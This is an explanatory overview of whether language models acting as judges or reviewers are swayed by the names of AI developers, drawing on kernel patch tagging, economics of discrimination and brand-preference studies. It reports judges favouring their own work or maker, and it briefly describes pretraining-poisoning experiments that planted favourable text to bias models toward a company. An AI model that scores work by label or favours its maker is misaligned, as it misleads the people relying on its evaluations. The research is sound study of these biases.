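# Reputation priors about AI developers in language model judgments

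## How the name of an AI developer reaches a model that is judging

Language models now review, grade and choose between pieces of work by other language models, and the text they are given often names the producer. Opinions about AI companies that a model picked up during training might affect its verdict. A *reputation prior* is a judge's expectation about the quality of a developer's or model's work before it reads that work.

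Code review for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is one example. Programmers propose changes to the kernel as patches, which they send to public mailing lists. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a contributor who had help from an AI tool should add a line to the patch's description naming the tool and the model version, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", where the last two words are ordinary code-checking programs. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced an automated reviewer that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and covers every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. A Google model can therefore review code written with help from an Anthropic model, and if it receives the whole message, it also receives the name, even though that line has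 no effect on how the code behaves.

Kernel developers disagree about whether naming the model is useful. In the thread *Stop false review statements*, Tso (2026) responded to a discussion of how anyone could assess Sashiko's reviews without knowing which model wrote them, saying that the tag specifies the model for a reason. About six weeks later, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM" (large language model), arguing that names give software companies free advertising and give readers little or no useful information. By October the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. The information may still appear in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, which a reviewing model could also receive. The news site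 LWN, in a passage that LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes, reported that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch and that the cover letter is now the suggested place to say so.

### What a model learns about AI companies

In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model (web pages, books, code, forum threads) and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Pretraining lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nobody labels which patterns the model should learn. Learning facts lowers the error, and so does learning opinions that recur often enough. For example, a model can better predict the rest of a forum post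 that begins "I went back to my old coding model because the new one kept" if its training has linked particular products with particular complaints.

Text about AI companies is plentiful, and much of it is evaluative, including reviews of new releases, leaderboards, arguments between users, and the companies' own announcements. Some of it is on the kernel mailing list. Earlier in the thread that Tso joined, someone had defended the use of a closed commercial model by saying that, as far as they knew, open models are not as good as the best closed ones. That message is in a public archive of the kind that developers collect for training. One such sentence would have very little effect on a model, but thousands that favor the same companies could teach it something like a ranking. The text may be more mixed than that, since a company that people discuss constantly may attract as much complaint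 as praise. Developers also filter their training text differently, so two models might not learn the same ranking.

After pretraining, developers train the model on example conversations, ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. This training can also shape how the model describes its maker and its maker's competitors. It may strengthen an association from pretraining, weaken it, or only keep it out of the model's open statements. A model that declines to rank AI companies when a user asks could still treat their names differently when it grades, so asking for its opinion of a company is a poor substitute for observing its judgments.

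A model's training text also ends at a certain date, called its *knowledge cutoff*, and the model has no information about later models unless someone supplies it. A judge with a cutoff in early 2025 cannot have learned from any review of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model in use in October 2026. But its training text will have included a great deal about earlier models that share the name "Claude". A reputation could thus attach to the company, to the model family (the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude or GPT) or to a single version. It may also be out of date. People wrote much of the praise for Claude 3 Opus in 2024, when it was among the strongest models available, and a judge may have learned that praise without learning much about how outdated it has become.

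### What an LLM judge does

An *LLM judge* is a language model used to score, compare or approve work. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and as a source of rewards in training. The paper writes the judge's input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is an instruction, Q a question and R a response. In scoring, the judge receives one response and returns a number, y = LLM(I, Q, R). In pairwise comparison, it receives two and returns a preference, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). Approval, as when a reviewing agent accepts a patch or sends it back, resembles scoring with a pass mark.

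Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used a very short scoring instruction that asked models to rate a document's writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and to return only the number. Ye and colleagues consider such scores fragile because a judge has trouble being objective without a reference answer, and details of the context easily sway it. They consider comparison less prone to this problem.

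When a judge compares two answers and reports only the winner, a developer's name can change the result even if it has little effect on the scores the judge would give. Suppose a judge would score two unlabelled answers 6.4 and 6.3 out of ten, and a respected name adds 0.2. If the name is attached to the weaker answer, that answer wins, and the user cannot see how close the two were. If the scores had been 8 and 4, the same name would not have changed the winner. How much a name matters therefore depends on the judge, on whether it is asked to score or compare, and on how close the answers are.

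Software joins the instruction, the work and any other material, including any information about the author, into a single sequence of tokens, and the judging model computes its verdict from all of it. A *source label* is any text in that sequence that identifies who or what produced the work. The prompt can include an instruction to ignore the label, but that instruction is only more text in the same sequence.

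### Where labels enter

Few people set out to tell a judge who wrote what. Labels mostly arrive because some other part of the process needs them:

- A column in a results file. Anyone comparing several models has to record which answer came from which, and the usual record is a table with a column for the model's name. Handing that table to an agent for grading hands over the names as well. *Value Leakage* (2026) reproduces the situation with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which open a file of questions and answers. The file credits the answers to various models, although one model wrote them all.
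- A filename. Popov saved identical documents under names such as `Document_from_Claude.md` and `Document_from_ChatGPT.md`. The worry behind the experiment is practical, since leading economics journals began in 2026 to use Refine.ink, a tool built on language models, to check papers before publication. A filename reaches the judge only if the software passes it along. OpenRouter, the service through which Popov reached the models, strips filenames from uploads, so Popov had to write them into the prompt.
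- Commit metadata, meaning the descriptive lines stored with a change to a program. The kernel's "Assisted-by" tag is one example, and some coding agents add a line crediting themselves by default.
- An agent's name in a transcript. When one agent hands parts of a job to others, the record of their messages usually shows who sent each one. If the senders go by the names of their underlying models, the coordinating agent has a label attached to every piece of work it receives.
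- A model description given to a router. *Routing* means choosing which model should handle a request or part of a task. A language model that does the choosing works from a list of candidates, typically with names, prices and a sentence or two about strengths.

Routing differs from the other cases because the router chooses before any work exists. A model judging a patch can check the code against what the name led it to expect, but a router has only the name and the description, so a reputation prior can affect its choice far more.

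### The halo effect

Psychologists found a similar problem in people long before language models existed. In 1920 Edward Thorndike examined officers' ratings of their soldiers and found that the marks for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be believable. He thought the officers' general feeling about each man had influenced every mark. This is the *halo effect*, in which a general good or bad impression of a source spreads to judgments of its particular qualities. In an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 118 students watch one of two taped interviews with the same instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version gave higher ratings to the instructor's looks, mannerisms and accent, and most of those asked denied that their liking had played any part.

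Nisbett and Wilson distinguished a weak form of the halo effect, in which an overall impression fills in qualities the rater knows little about, from a strong form, in which it alters ratings of things the rater can examine. A router that trusts a famous name could show the weak form, but only the strong form would change a reviewer's opinion of code the reviewer can read in full. Their paper also discusses an earlier experiment closer to the kernel case, in which Landy and Sigall (1974) found that male students rated an essay more highly when they believed an attractive woman had written it. Nisbett and Wilson did not consider this strictly a halo effect, partly because the students were rating a person's work rather than the person. The same reservation applies when a language model grades another model's code, where the term is borrowed from psychology.

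### What else could move the verdict

Language models may have learned a ranking of AI developers from their training text, and that ranking may change how they judge identical work. A changed verdict alone isn't enough to show this. If a Gemini reviewer judges a patch more harshly when a tag names Claude 3 Opus than when there is no tag, a negative prior about Anthropic's models would explain the difference, but so would several factors unrelated to reputation.

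*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own work above equally good work by others. Ye and colleagues list it among twelve biases of LLM judges under the name self-enhancement. It can occur without a label, since a judge may favour its own writing style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses false labels to separate the effect of the label from that of actual authorship. In one condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluates a selection of story elements made by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus but is told that the selection is its own.

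*Own-company bias* is broader. A model may favour the company that made it, or that company's other models, including ones that write nothing like it. This bias is especially easy to confuse with the effect of reputation, because the companies whose models most often serve as judges are also among the most admired. If a GPT model prefers answers labelled as GPT's, the cause might be a bias towards its own developer, or it might be favourable press coverage that other judges were also trained on.

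The judge may also hold a general attitude to AI-made work, regardless of who developed the AI. Among kernel developers this attitude is explicit. In a reply about removing the attribution requirement, the maintainer who signs as greg k-h accepted any wording for the tag as long as it showed that a patch needed to be evaluated differently from one made only by a person. Brauner's version, "Assisted-by: LLM", would convey that without naming a brand. *The Silent Judge* (2025) examines the attitude in models by labeling answers HUMAN, LLM, UNKNOWN or EXPERT. Such neutral-looking marks may become common, as Popov points out, because European Union law requires AI systems to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form.

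Finally, the judge may be reacting to the presence of a label, whatever its content. An extra line changes the prompt, and a line about authorship may suggest that authorship is relevant. Ye and colleagues describe a bias they call compassion fade, in which a judge behaves differently when it is given well-known model names instead of anonymous aliases. Because an alias is also a label, that comparison doesn't show what a judge would do without one. Researchers can test for an effect of the label itself with a *placebo label*, an invented or generic name that carries no reputation. Popov's second study includes something close to one, a filename that ends in `_v2` and contains no one's name.

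## When reputation should count, and how its effect is measured

A kernel maintainer who has seen most patches from one coding tool fail has good reason to test the next one more carefully, even if it looks fine. Reputation can be evidence about things that are hard to see in the work, such as a bug that appears only under heavy load. A *label effect*, the change in a judgment when only the work's source label changes, is therefore not automatically a mistake. Whether it is one depends largely on how the judgment will be used.

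### The best estimate of one piece of work

Suppose the quality q of a developer's work varies from piece to piece and follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance t². The mean m is the developer's reputation, and for now it is accurate. The judge cannot observe q. It has only a reading, x = q + e, in which the error e is also normal, averages zero and has variance s². Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an expectation in the light of evidence, gives the estimate with the smallest expected squared error:

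(s²·m + t²·x) / (s² + t²)

This is a weighted average of the reputation and the reading. The reputation gets more weight when the reading is less reliable, and less weight when the developer's work is more uneven.

Suppose two developers' work averages 7 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and the variance of each developer's work and the variance of the judge's reading error are both 1. The judge receives the same text under each name, and its reading is 6.5 both times. Its best estimate is (7 + 6.5)/2 = 6.75 under the first name and (6 + 6.5)/2 = 6.25 under the second. Over many pieces of work that really came from these developers, a judge that scored this way would have an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for a judge that ignored the names and reported its reading.

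The same text can deserve two different scores, depending on which developer is named, because a reading of 6.5 leaves its true quality uncertain, and texts with that reading are better on average when they come from the first developer. When an experiment swaps the names on a single text, at least one name is false, and a judge that relies on it errs because the experimenter gave it false information.

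The size of a justified label effect depends on how hard the work is to assess. The two estimates are 0.2 apart if s² falls to 0.25, and 0.8 apart if it rises to 4. With a perfect reading, the name should make no difference. A name might therefore legitimately affect the score of an essay, but it is hard to defend such an effect on the score of a sum when the judge has been given the correct answer.

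### When the same estimate becomes an error

People also use scores to compare developers, usually by averaging over many pieces of work. Suppose the two developers are equally good, with a true average of 6.5, but have reputations of 7 and 6. Over enough work, the reading errors cancel, and the average reading is 6.5 for both. But the judge has mixed reputation into every score, so the averages come out at 6.75 and 6.25. Scoring more work doesn't remove this half-point gap.

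Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, derive the general result for employers who estimate a worker's skill from a test. In the notation used here, work of true quality q receives an expected score of (1 − γ)·m + γ·q, where γ = t²/(s² + t²) is the reliability of the reading. Averaging the scores from more tests does not remove the term (1 − γ)·m.

This counts the prior twice. People compare developers to learn something beyond what they already believed, but a reader who treats the averages as new evidence adds the reputation to scores that already include it. Suppose a user who knows both reputations assumes the judge's scores of 6.75 and 6.25 reflect only the text, and combines them with the reputations of 7 and 6 using the same formula. The results are 6.875 and 6.125, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.75 with no new evidence from the text.

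If the reputations are accurate, the averages will be correct, at 7 and 6. The comparison is still a poor test of the reputations, because half of the gap would have appeared even if the developers had been equally good. A maintainer deciding about one patch may want the best estimate, which takes reputation into account, while someone building a leaderboard wants the reading without it.

### Why the gap can last

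A judge can correct reputations by learning from its own scores. Suppose each developer's average score becomes its new reputation after every round. If the developers' reputations start one point apart, their averages are 0.5 apart in the first round, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. Each round multiplies the gap by s²/(s² + t²), because it adds new readings that center on the same 6.5. The gap shrinks more slowly when the readings are noisier, and at s² = 4 about half a point remains after three rounds.

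A language model whose training has ended doesn't do this, because its parameters no longer change. Unless someone puts earlier results into its prompt, it starts every judgment from the same 7 and 6, even after a text it praised turns out to be full of errors. The gap stays at half a point for as long as people use that version. A later model may train on published leaderboards, including ones this judge helped to produce, so some correction could happen between versions. But if hundreds of web pages repeat one leaderboard, the later model may treat a single set of scores as hundreds of independent ones.

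Economists disagree about how long people's mistaken beliefs last. Aigner and Cain doubted that employers would go on overrating one group, since they would overpay its members and lose out to competitors who did not. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination and learning*, contrasts static models like theirs with later work by Altonji and Pierret, who modeled employers as learning over time. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that many decisions produce little or no feedback, so wrong beliefs can persist indefinitely. LLM judges seem closer to that case. A company that uses a biased judge could lose customers to competitors, but only if someone notices the bias, and a user who sees only labelled scores has nothing to compare them with.

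### Belief, taste and mistaken belief

The economists' models come from a debate about why employers treat equally productive workers differently. One answer is a taste model, in which the worker's identity itself affects the employer's payoff, so the employer may offer different salaries to two equally productive people (*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, 2022). In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker recalls using "discrimination coefficients" to study prejudice and hostility towards particular groups.

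The other answer is belief. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, considered employers who have no distaste for any group but know little about individual applicants. Phelps compared them to a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel. The traveller sometimes misses a better dinner, but the rule is rational if finding out about restaurants is expensive and the traveller believes the hotel's is worse at least half the time. Employers who use race or sex as a stand-in for missing information predict skill by the weighted average given above. Phelps did not excuse this behaviour, and wrote that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." Arrow (1971), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, is the other early source of this theory. In Arrow's version, employers' low expectations of a group can bring about the low performance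 they expect.

Phelps also considered groups that differ in variance. Suppose two AI developers both average 6.5, but the variance of their work is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, with s² = 1. A text that reads as 8.5 gets 7.5 under the first developer's name and 8 under the second's. A text that reads as 4.5 gets 5.5 under the first and 5 under the second. The label's effects on good and bad work cancel out on average, so a study that reports only the average would miss them.

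A reputation prior is a bias based on belief. A judge model's bias toward the company that made it may be closer to a taste, for example if training rewarded flattering treatment of that company. The bias would then add a fixed amount to the score, however clearly the judge could see the quality of the work.

These two can be hard to tell apart when the belief is wrong. Bohren and colleagues asked 577 people to act as employers and make wage offers to workers who had answered 50 mathematics questions. The employers saw each worker's nationality, age and gender, but not the score. They offered an average of 32.85 cents to workers from India and 30.71 cents to workers from the United States, although the two groups had done equally well. A researcher who assumed accurate beliefs would have attributed the difference to taste. But the employers also reported their beliefs about the scores, and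 they wrongly expected the Americans to do much worse. When they learned the true averages, they shifted their next offers toward correcting the mistake. Bohren and colleagues also reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination and found that only seven had tested for inaccurate beliefs.

Swapping developers' names on one text is the same design as sending employers identical résumés under different names. Bohren and colleagues prove that this design can show that a name matters, but not whether the cause is taste, accurate belief or mistaken belief. Both remedies they propose are harder to apply to a language model.

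One way to tell a belief from a taste is to ask the judge for the belief directly, which worked with paid employers but is unreliable with models that avoid ranking AI companies openly. Another is to vary how much evidence the judge has. In the example with means of 7 and 6, using four independent readings instead of one would cut the effect of the belief from 0.5 to 0.2, while a taste that adds 0.5 would still add 0.5. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, because the judge might give a different kind, such as test results shown to a code reviewer alongside the code, more weight for some developers than for others.

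### Four measurements

Suppose a GPT model, acting as judge, scores one text 6.4 with no label, 6.1 under an invented model name, 6.3 under Claude's name and 6.6 under GPT's. Researchers would average over many texts, but one is enough to show how each measurement works.

The label effect is J(w, A) − J(w, B), where J is the judge's score, w is the work, and A and B are two labels, or a label and no label. Compared with blind evaluation (no source labels), Claude's name lowers the score by 0.1 and GPT's raises it by 0.2. For judges that rank rather than score, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, give a stricter definition. They call a judge cue-invariant if Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X), meaning that with the texts X fixed, changing the labels or other cues C doesn't change the probability of any ranking r. They also require the features that the researcher measures in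 the judge's explanations to stay the same on average.

To test this, Tapwal and colleagues showed judges pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by older software that copies out sentences. The pairs had no labels, true labels, swapped labels or uninformative badges, and in a further condition the judges saw swapped labels first and then the true ones. The labels and badges both substantially changed the judges' verdicts and explanations. The labels named kinds of system, so the result doesn't concern developers' reputations, but the same method could be used to test them. The method also counts ties separately. If a label raises the favored summary's share of wins from 40% to 55%, the shift towards the label is 15 points. If it only turns wins into ties, the label has had an effect but has not helped the summary it favors.

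The placebo contrast is the score under a real name minus the score under a placebo label, instead of minus the unlabelled score. In code review, for example, a researcher can attach an invented model's name to the same snippet. In the GPT judge's scores, this contrast is +0.2 for Claude and +0.5 for GPT. Claude's name appears to help when compared with an invented name, even though it appears to hurt when compared with no label, because naming any AI model lowered the score by 0.3. An invented name isn't perfectly neutral, since a judge may give lower scores to work from an unfamiliar developer. Using several invented names helps, because a difference between two real names means little if it is no bigger than the differences among the invented ones.

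The own-family contrast is the judge's score under its own family's name minus its average score under other families' names. With Claude as the only other family, it is +0.3 here. Reputation alone could produce that difference, so it needs to be compared with the same difference for judges from other companies. If judges from neither OpenAI nor Anthropic score the text 0.2 higher under GPT's name than under Claude's, self-preference or own-company bias can account for only the remaining 0.1. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids the problem by using "your own selection" and "another language model", which don't name a model family.

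Comparing judges' rankings tests where the effect comes from. If several models learned one ranking of developers from similar text, their label effects should put the names in a similar order. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of names and d is the difference between a name's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Two judges that order five names identically except for one neighboring pair have a correlation of 0.9, but two random orderings of five names would agree at least that well about one time in 24. Studies therefore need many names, or many judges, for agreement to be strong evidence.

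The table shows what reputation and the four rival explanations each predict if they act alone and the work is the same under every label. The last column leaves out each judge's own family.

| Explanation | Label effect | Contrast with a placebo | Own-family contrast | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation prior | Differs by developer; larger when the work is hard to assess | Above zero for admired names, below zero for distrusted ones | About what other judges show for the same family | Positive, if the judges learned from similar text |
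| Self-preference | None from style, since the text is the same; a rise under the judge's own name if it accepts the label | Above zero only for the judge's own name | Above what other judges show, but only for the judge's own name | None |
| Own-company bias | A rise under any name from the judge's maker | Above zero only for names from the maker | Above what other judges show, for all the maker's models | None |
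| General attitude to AI-made work | The same shift under every AI name | Zero if the placebo is an invented AI model | Zero | None, since all the names tie |
| Having any label | The same shift under every label | Zero | Zero | None, since all the names tie |

Researchers cannot separate the last two explanations by naming an invented AI model, because both predict that it will get the same score as a real one. They need a placebo that doesn't mention AI, such as the `_v2` filename in Popov's study. To separate self-preference from own-company bias, they can name another model made by the judge's developer, which should raise the score only if the bias extends to the company.

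Disagreement among the judges is also weaker evidence than agreement. It would count against a single ranking shared by all models, but each judge could still be scoring by a stable ranking of its own.

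## Evidence that models rank brands and sources they read about

If language models have learned a ranking of AI developers from their training text, they have probably also learned rankings of organizations such as newspapers, shops and universities, since people have written about those for much longer. Researchers have studied these organizations more closely than they have studied AI companies, and the evidence that models rank them is fairly strong, especially for news outlets.

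### Newspapers, journals and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Microsoft's Phi-4 and several small Llama and Qwen models. It covered news outlets, online shops, and research journals and conferences, and it measured each model's preferences in two ways. In direct tests, the model received only two names and ranked them, for example by journalistic standards. In indirect tests, it chose between two items of equivalent content, each with a source attached. The news items were short articles that a language model had written on the same topic, the research items were paraphrases of one paper's title and abstract, and the shopping items were the same product under two shops' names. The tests controlled for the order of the items, so a model that judged by content alone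 should have chosen each source about half the time.

A source's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it wins, and the spread of the scores shows how firm a model's ranking is. If a model has no preference, every source scores 50% and the standard deviation is zero. If it always follows one fixed order, the scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 points for the 60 outlets in the main news test. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini about those outlets directly, the standard deviation was 29.0, so its ranking was nearly complete and consistent. When it chose between articles, the standard deviation was 18.1, so the outlet's name still mattered a great deal even though the model could also consider the articles themselves.

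Khan and colleagues also found that models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly, with strong correlations on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that, like Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1. The smallest Llama and Qwen models, which barely preferred any source, agreed less with the rest, as expected. With 60 names, chance can hardly explain the agreement. Khan and colleagues suggest it may come from web text the models have in common, but they did not test this.

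The preferences depended on context. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when its name was on medical papers and 19% when it was on computer vision papers. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. The models have thus learned something more detailed than a single ranking by prestige. If they treat AI developers similarly, a company known for its coding tools might benefit from its name when a model reviews code but not when the model judges an essay.

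Models' stated preferences among sources did not reliably predict their choices. Mistral's small model Ministral-8B ranked 70 shops very consistently when asked (a standard deviation of 28.8), but showed almost no preference when choosing between identical products (a standard deviation of 0.4). Phi-4 ranked the shops about as firmly and did act on its ranking, with a standard deviation of 20.2 in its choices. Position may explain part of the difference, because a model that always took the first product would choose every shop 50% of the time once the order was balanced. Stated preferences and choices also differed for news, where GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing articles.

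Khan and colleagues also used real news. For each of 3,855 events from the news aggregator AllSides, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the choices tended to follow the names. Most of the larger models had favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they kept favoring those names when the articles came from right-leaning outlets. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about outlets did little to change this.

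These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. For ten of the twelve most frequent sites, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. Ten models favored Booking.com, while half of them avoided Expedia, another travel booking site. Items that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, so Song and colleagues also took fixed pairs of items and swapped the sites shown with them. In shopping, the models chose an item 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was shown with a preferred site than with an avoided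 one.

### Brand against quality

Even a very weak preference can decide between equivalent items. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) measured how much better a rival has to be before a model recommends it instead. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

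That dominance disappeared when the invented brand had clearly better specifications. The models then chose the real brand in less than 5% of head-to-head comparisons. Chu and Hou then varied the size of the advantage and estimated that an extra 0.075 stars in the rating was enough for the invented brand to win half its trials. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won only 22% of trials with Claude, compared with 83% with Gemini and 92% with GPT-4o mini. Across 14,395 trials, the ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in how the models ranked products, and brand explained 1.2%.

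The same preference can therefore appear totally dominant or almost absent, depending on what other information the model has. Brand mattered most for products of middling quality, where the specifications gave no clear answer. The design also made quality unusually easy to see, because the model could read it from a few numbers, which a code reviewer doesn't have for a patch.

Song and colleagues' agents had the harder job of judging from a title and a short extract whether an item met each requirement, and the source often influenced their choices more than quality did. The comparison covered pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agents typically took the worse item 68% of the time. They took it 2% of the time when the sites were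 reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral. Some of this gap may come from qualities of the items that the requirements didn't capture, but the results fit the weighted average described earlier, in which reputation counts for more when the work is harder to assess.

Chu and Hou compared a known brand with unknown ones, so their result could mean that models trust any name they recognize, without ranking known names against each other. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) provides evidence on this from generative search, in which a chatbot answers shopping questions and may search the web first. The study covers 19,200 answers to questions from the Italian market and measures each brand's popularity by how often people searched for it on Google. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar mentioned brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often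 as the average brand.

Popular brands may simply be better, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment in which four models ranked five product pages. They changed only the names on one page. It ranked better under its own brand, with an average rank of 3.21, than under an invented one, with 3.65. But when they tried two other real brands on the page, the more famous one ranked only 0.05 of a place higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results support the earlier caution that an invented name isn't a perfectly neutral placebo label.

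### Authors and their institutions

Peer review is closer to the case of AI developers, because the reviewer judges a piece of work and the name belongs to whoever produced it. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models repeatedly evaluated the same manuscript, with and without details of an invented author. The researchers varied the author's name and the prestige of the author's institution. The paper also reports two other audits. In one, models evaluating economics papers favored men, well-known economists and authors from elite institutions. In the other, models reviewing machine-learning papers consistently favored highly ranked institutions.

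The quality of a research paper is harder to judge than a star rating, so the weak effect of brand in the skincare experiment offers little reassurance about how models judge papers. Human reviewers have similar biases, and models train on text shaped by those biases. Like the résumé experiments, these audits cannot show whether a preference for prestige rests on accurate beliefs.

### AI companies

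Most available figures on how often chatbots name each AI company come from public relations firms and vendors. These figures generally give the percentage of answers to a set of questions in which a company's name appears. A company can score well for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, since an answer may name it as a cautionary example, because it is the market leader, or because the question was about it.

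Link counts have the same weakness. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) analyzed 167,551 links from chatbots' answers about 128 brands but did not estimate how the links affect a brand's reputation. In the Polish data, four recruitment sites received 637 links, more than twice as many as Polish Wikipedia. A link to a job site is poor evidence that a model rates the employer's products highly.

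*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) measured the difference between the brands that models mention and the brands they favor. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. Some questions asked the model to name a brand, and others asked for a recommendation and then for the one brand it would pick. The most common answer differed between the two types of question in 26 of the 42 categories. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but picked Brooks. For AI assistants, they most often named Siri but picked Claude.

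Parikh's study comes close to a scholarly measurement of how models regard AI products, but the result depends heavily on which models took part. When asked for a recommendation, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. ChatGPT was the overall favorite with that wording. Recommending an assistant is also different from judging its work, since a model might recommend one for its price or privacy policy without expecting it to write better code.

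Models can also answer consistently for reasons other than esteem. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek recommended their top brand in 70 to 76% of responses, averaged over many topics. But models can be at least as consistent about meaningless labels. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a version of Cohere's Command model had to choose among four arbitrary labels and chose "RV" in 47 of 48 usable responses. Grok 3 chose whichever label came first in all 50 of its responses.

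Another approach is to measure how favorably models discuss each company. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and had judge models score how favorable the responses were. They wanted to know whether models go easier on their own makers. Their statistical analysis therefore includes a separate term for each story, which absorbs any general tendency to treat one company better than another.

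Ranking the companies by their raw average scores would not solve this, because their scandals differ. In the larger pool of news that Finke and Casper drew from, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the average reputational risk of a story at 6.0 out of 10 for xAI, 5.0 for Meta and 2.9 for Anthropic. If models responded less harshly to the stories about Anthropic, the reason might be that those stories were less serious. The ratings also suggest that press coverage, some of which ends up in training text, is quite different for each of these companies, though the ratings may partly reflect Gemini's own bias for or against them.

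Models share a ranking of newspapers, but none of these measurements shows that they share a ranking of AI developers, and experiments with code reviewers have not found one.

### Where the rankings come from

A chatbot that searches the web could pick up a company's reputation from the pages it finds rather than from its training. Monaco and colleagues checked this by turning search off. The effect of popularity was nearly the same: a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. Memory can also influence what a model searches for. In questions about travel, GPT-5.5's first search query already contained 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular ones. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked for recommendations in all 42 categories, it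 never searched. A model reading a patch will often have no web pages about the developer, so any reputation it applies must then come from its training or its prompt.

Much of what models use to rank brands seems to come from pretraining. Parikh tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The copy that had only been pretrained could not yet give advice, but it could complete sentences. It completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. It had apparently learned both which browser people mention and which one they recommend.

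How often an outlet's name appears doesn't predict its ranking. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of pretraining text for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. These counts include criticism as well as praise. The collections are also only stand-ins for the tested models' training text, which is not public.

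To show that training text causes a preference, researchers have to change the text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes an early experiment in which dialogues in the pretraining text always favored one product over a rival, such as HP printers over Epson ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, ran a similar experiment with pairs of companies, including Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with and without a small amount of text that favored one company, and then measured which company's name each model gave a higher probability in favorable statements it had not seen. The added text clearly shifted the models toward the favored company. Most of the shift disappeared after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, and the larger models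 kept less of it than the smaller ones. The models that people use as judges are far larger, and a real reputation rests on much more varied text, so it is hard to say how much of that reputation would survive the same training.

Training after pretraining can also change a model's ranking. DeepSeek and Meta each trained an assistant from the same pretrained Llama model. Khan and colleagues had both assistants choose between news articles. The standard deviation of the outlets' scores was 4.1 for DeepSeek's assistant and 19.0 for Meta's.

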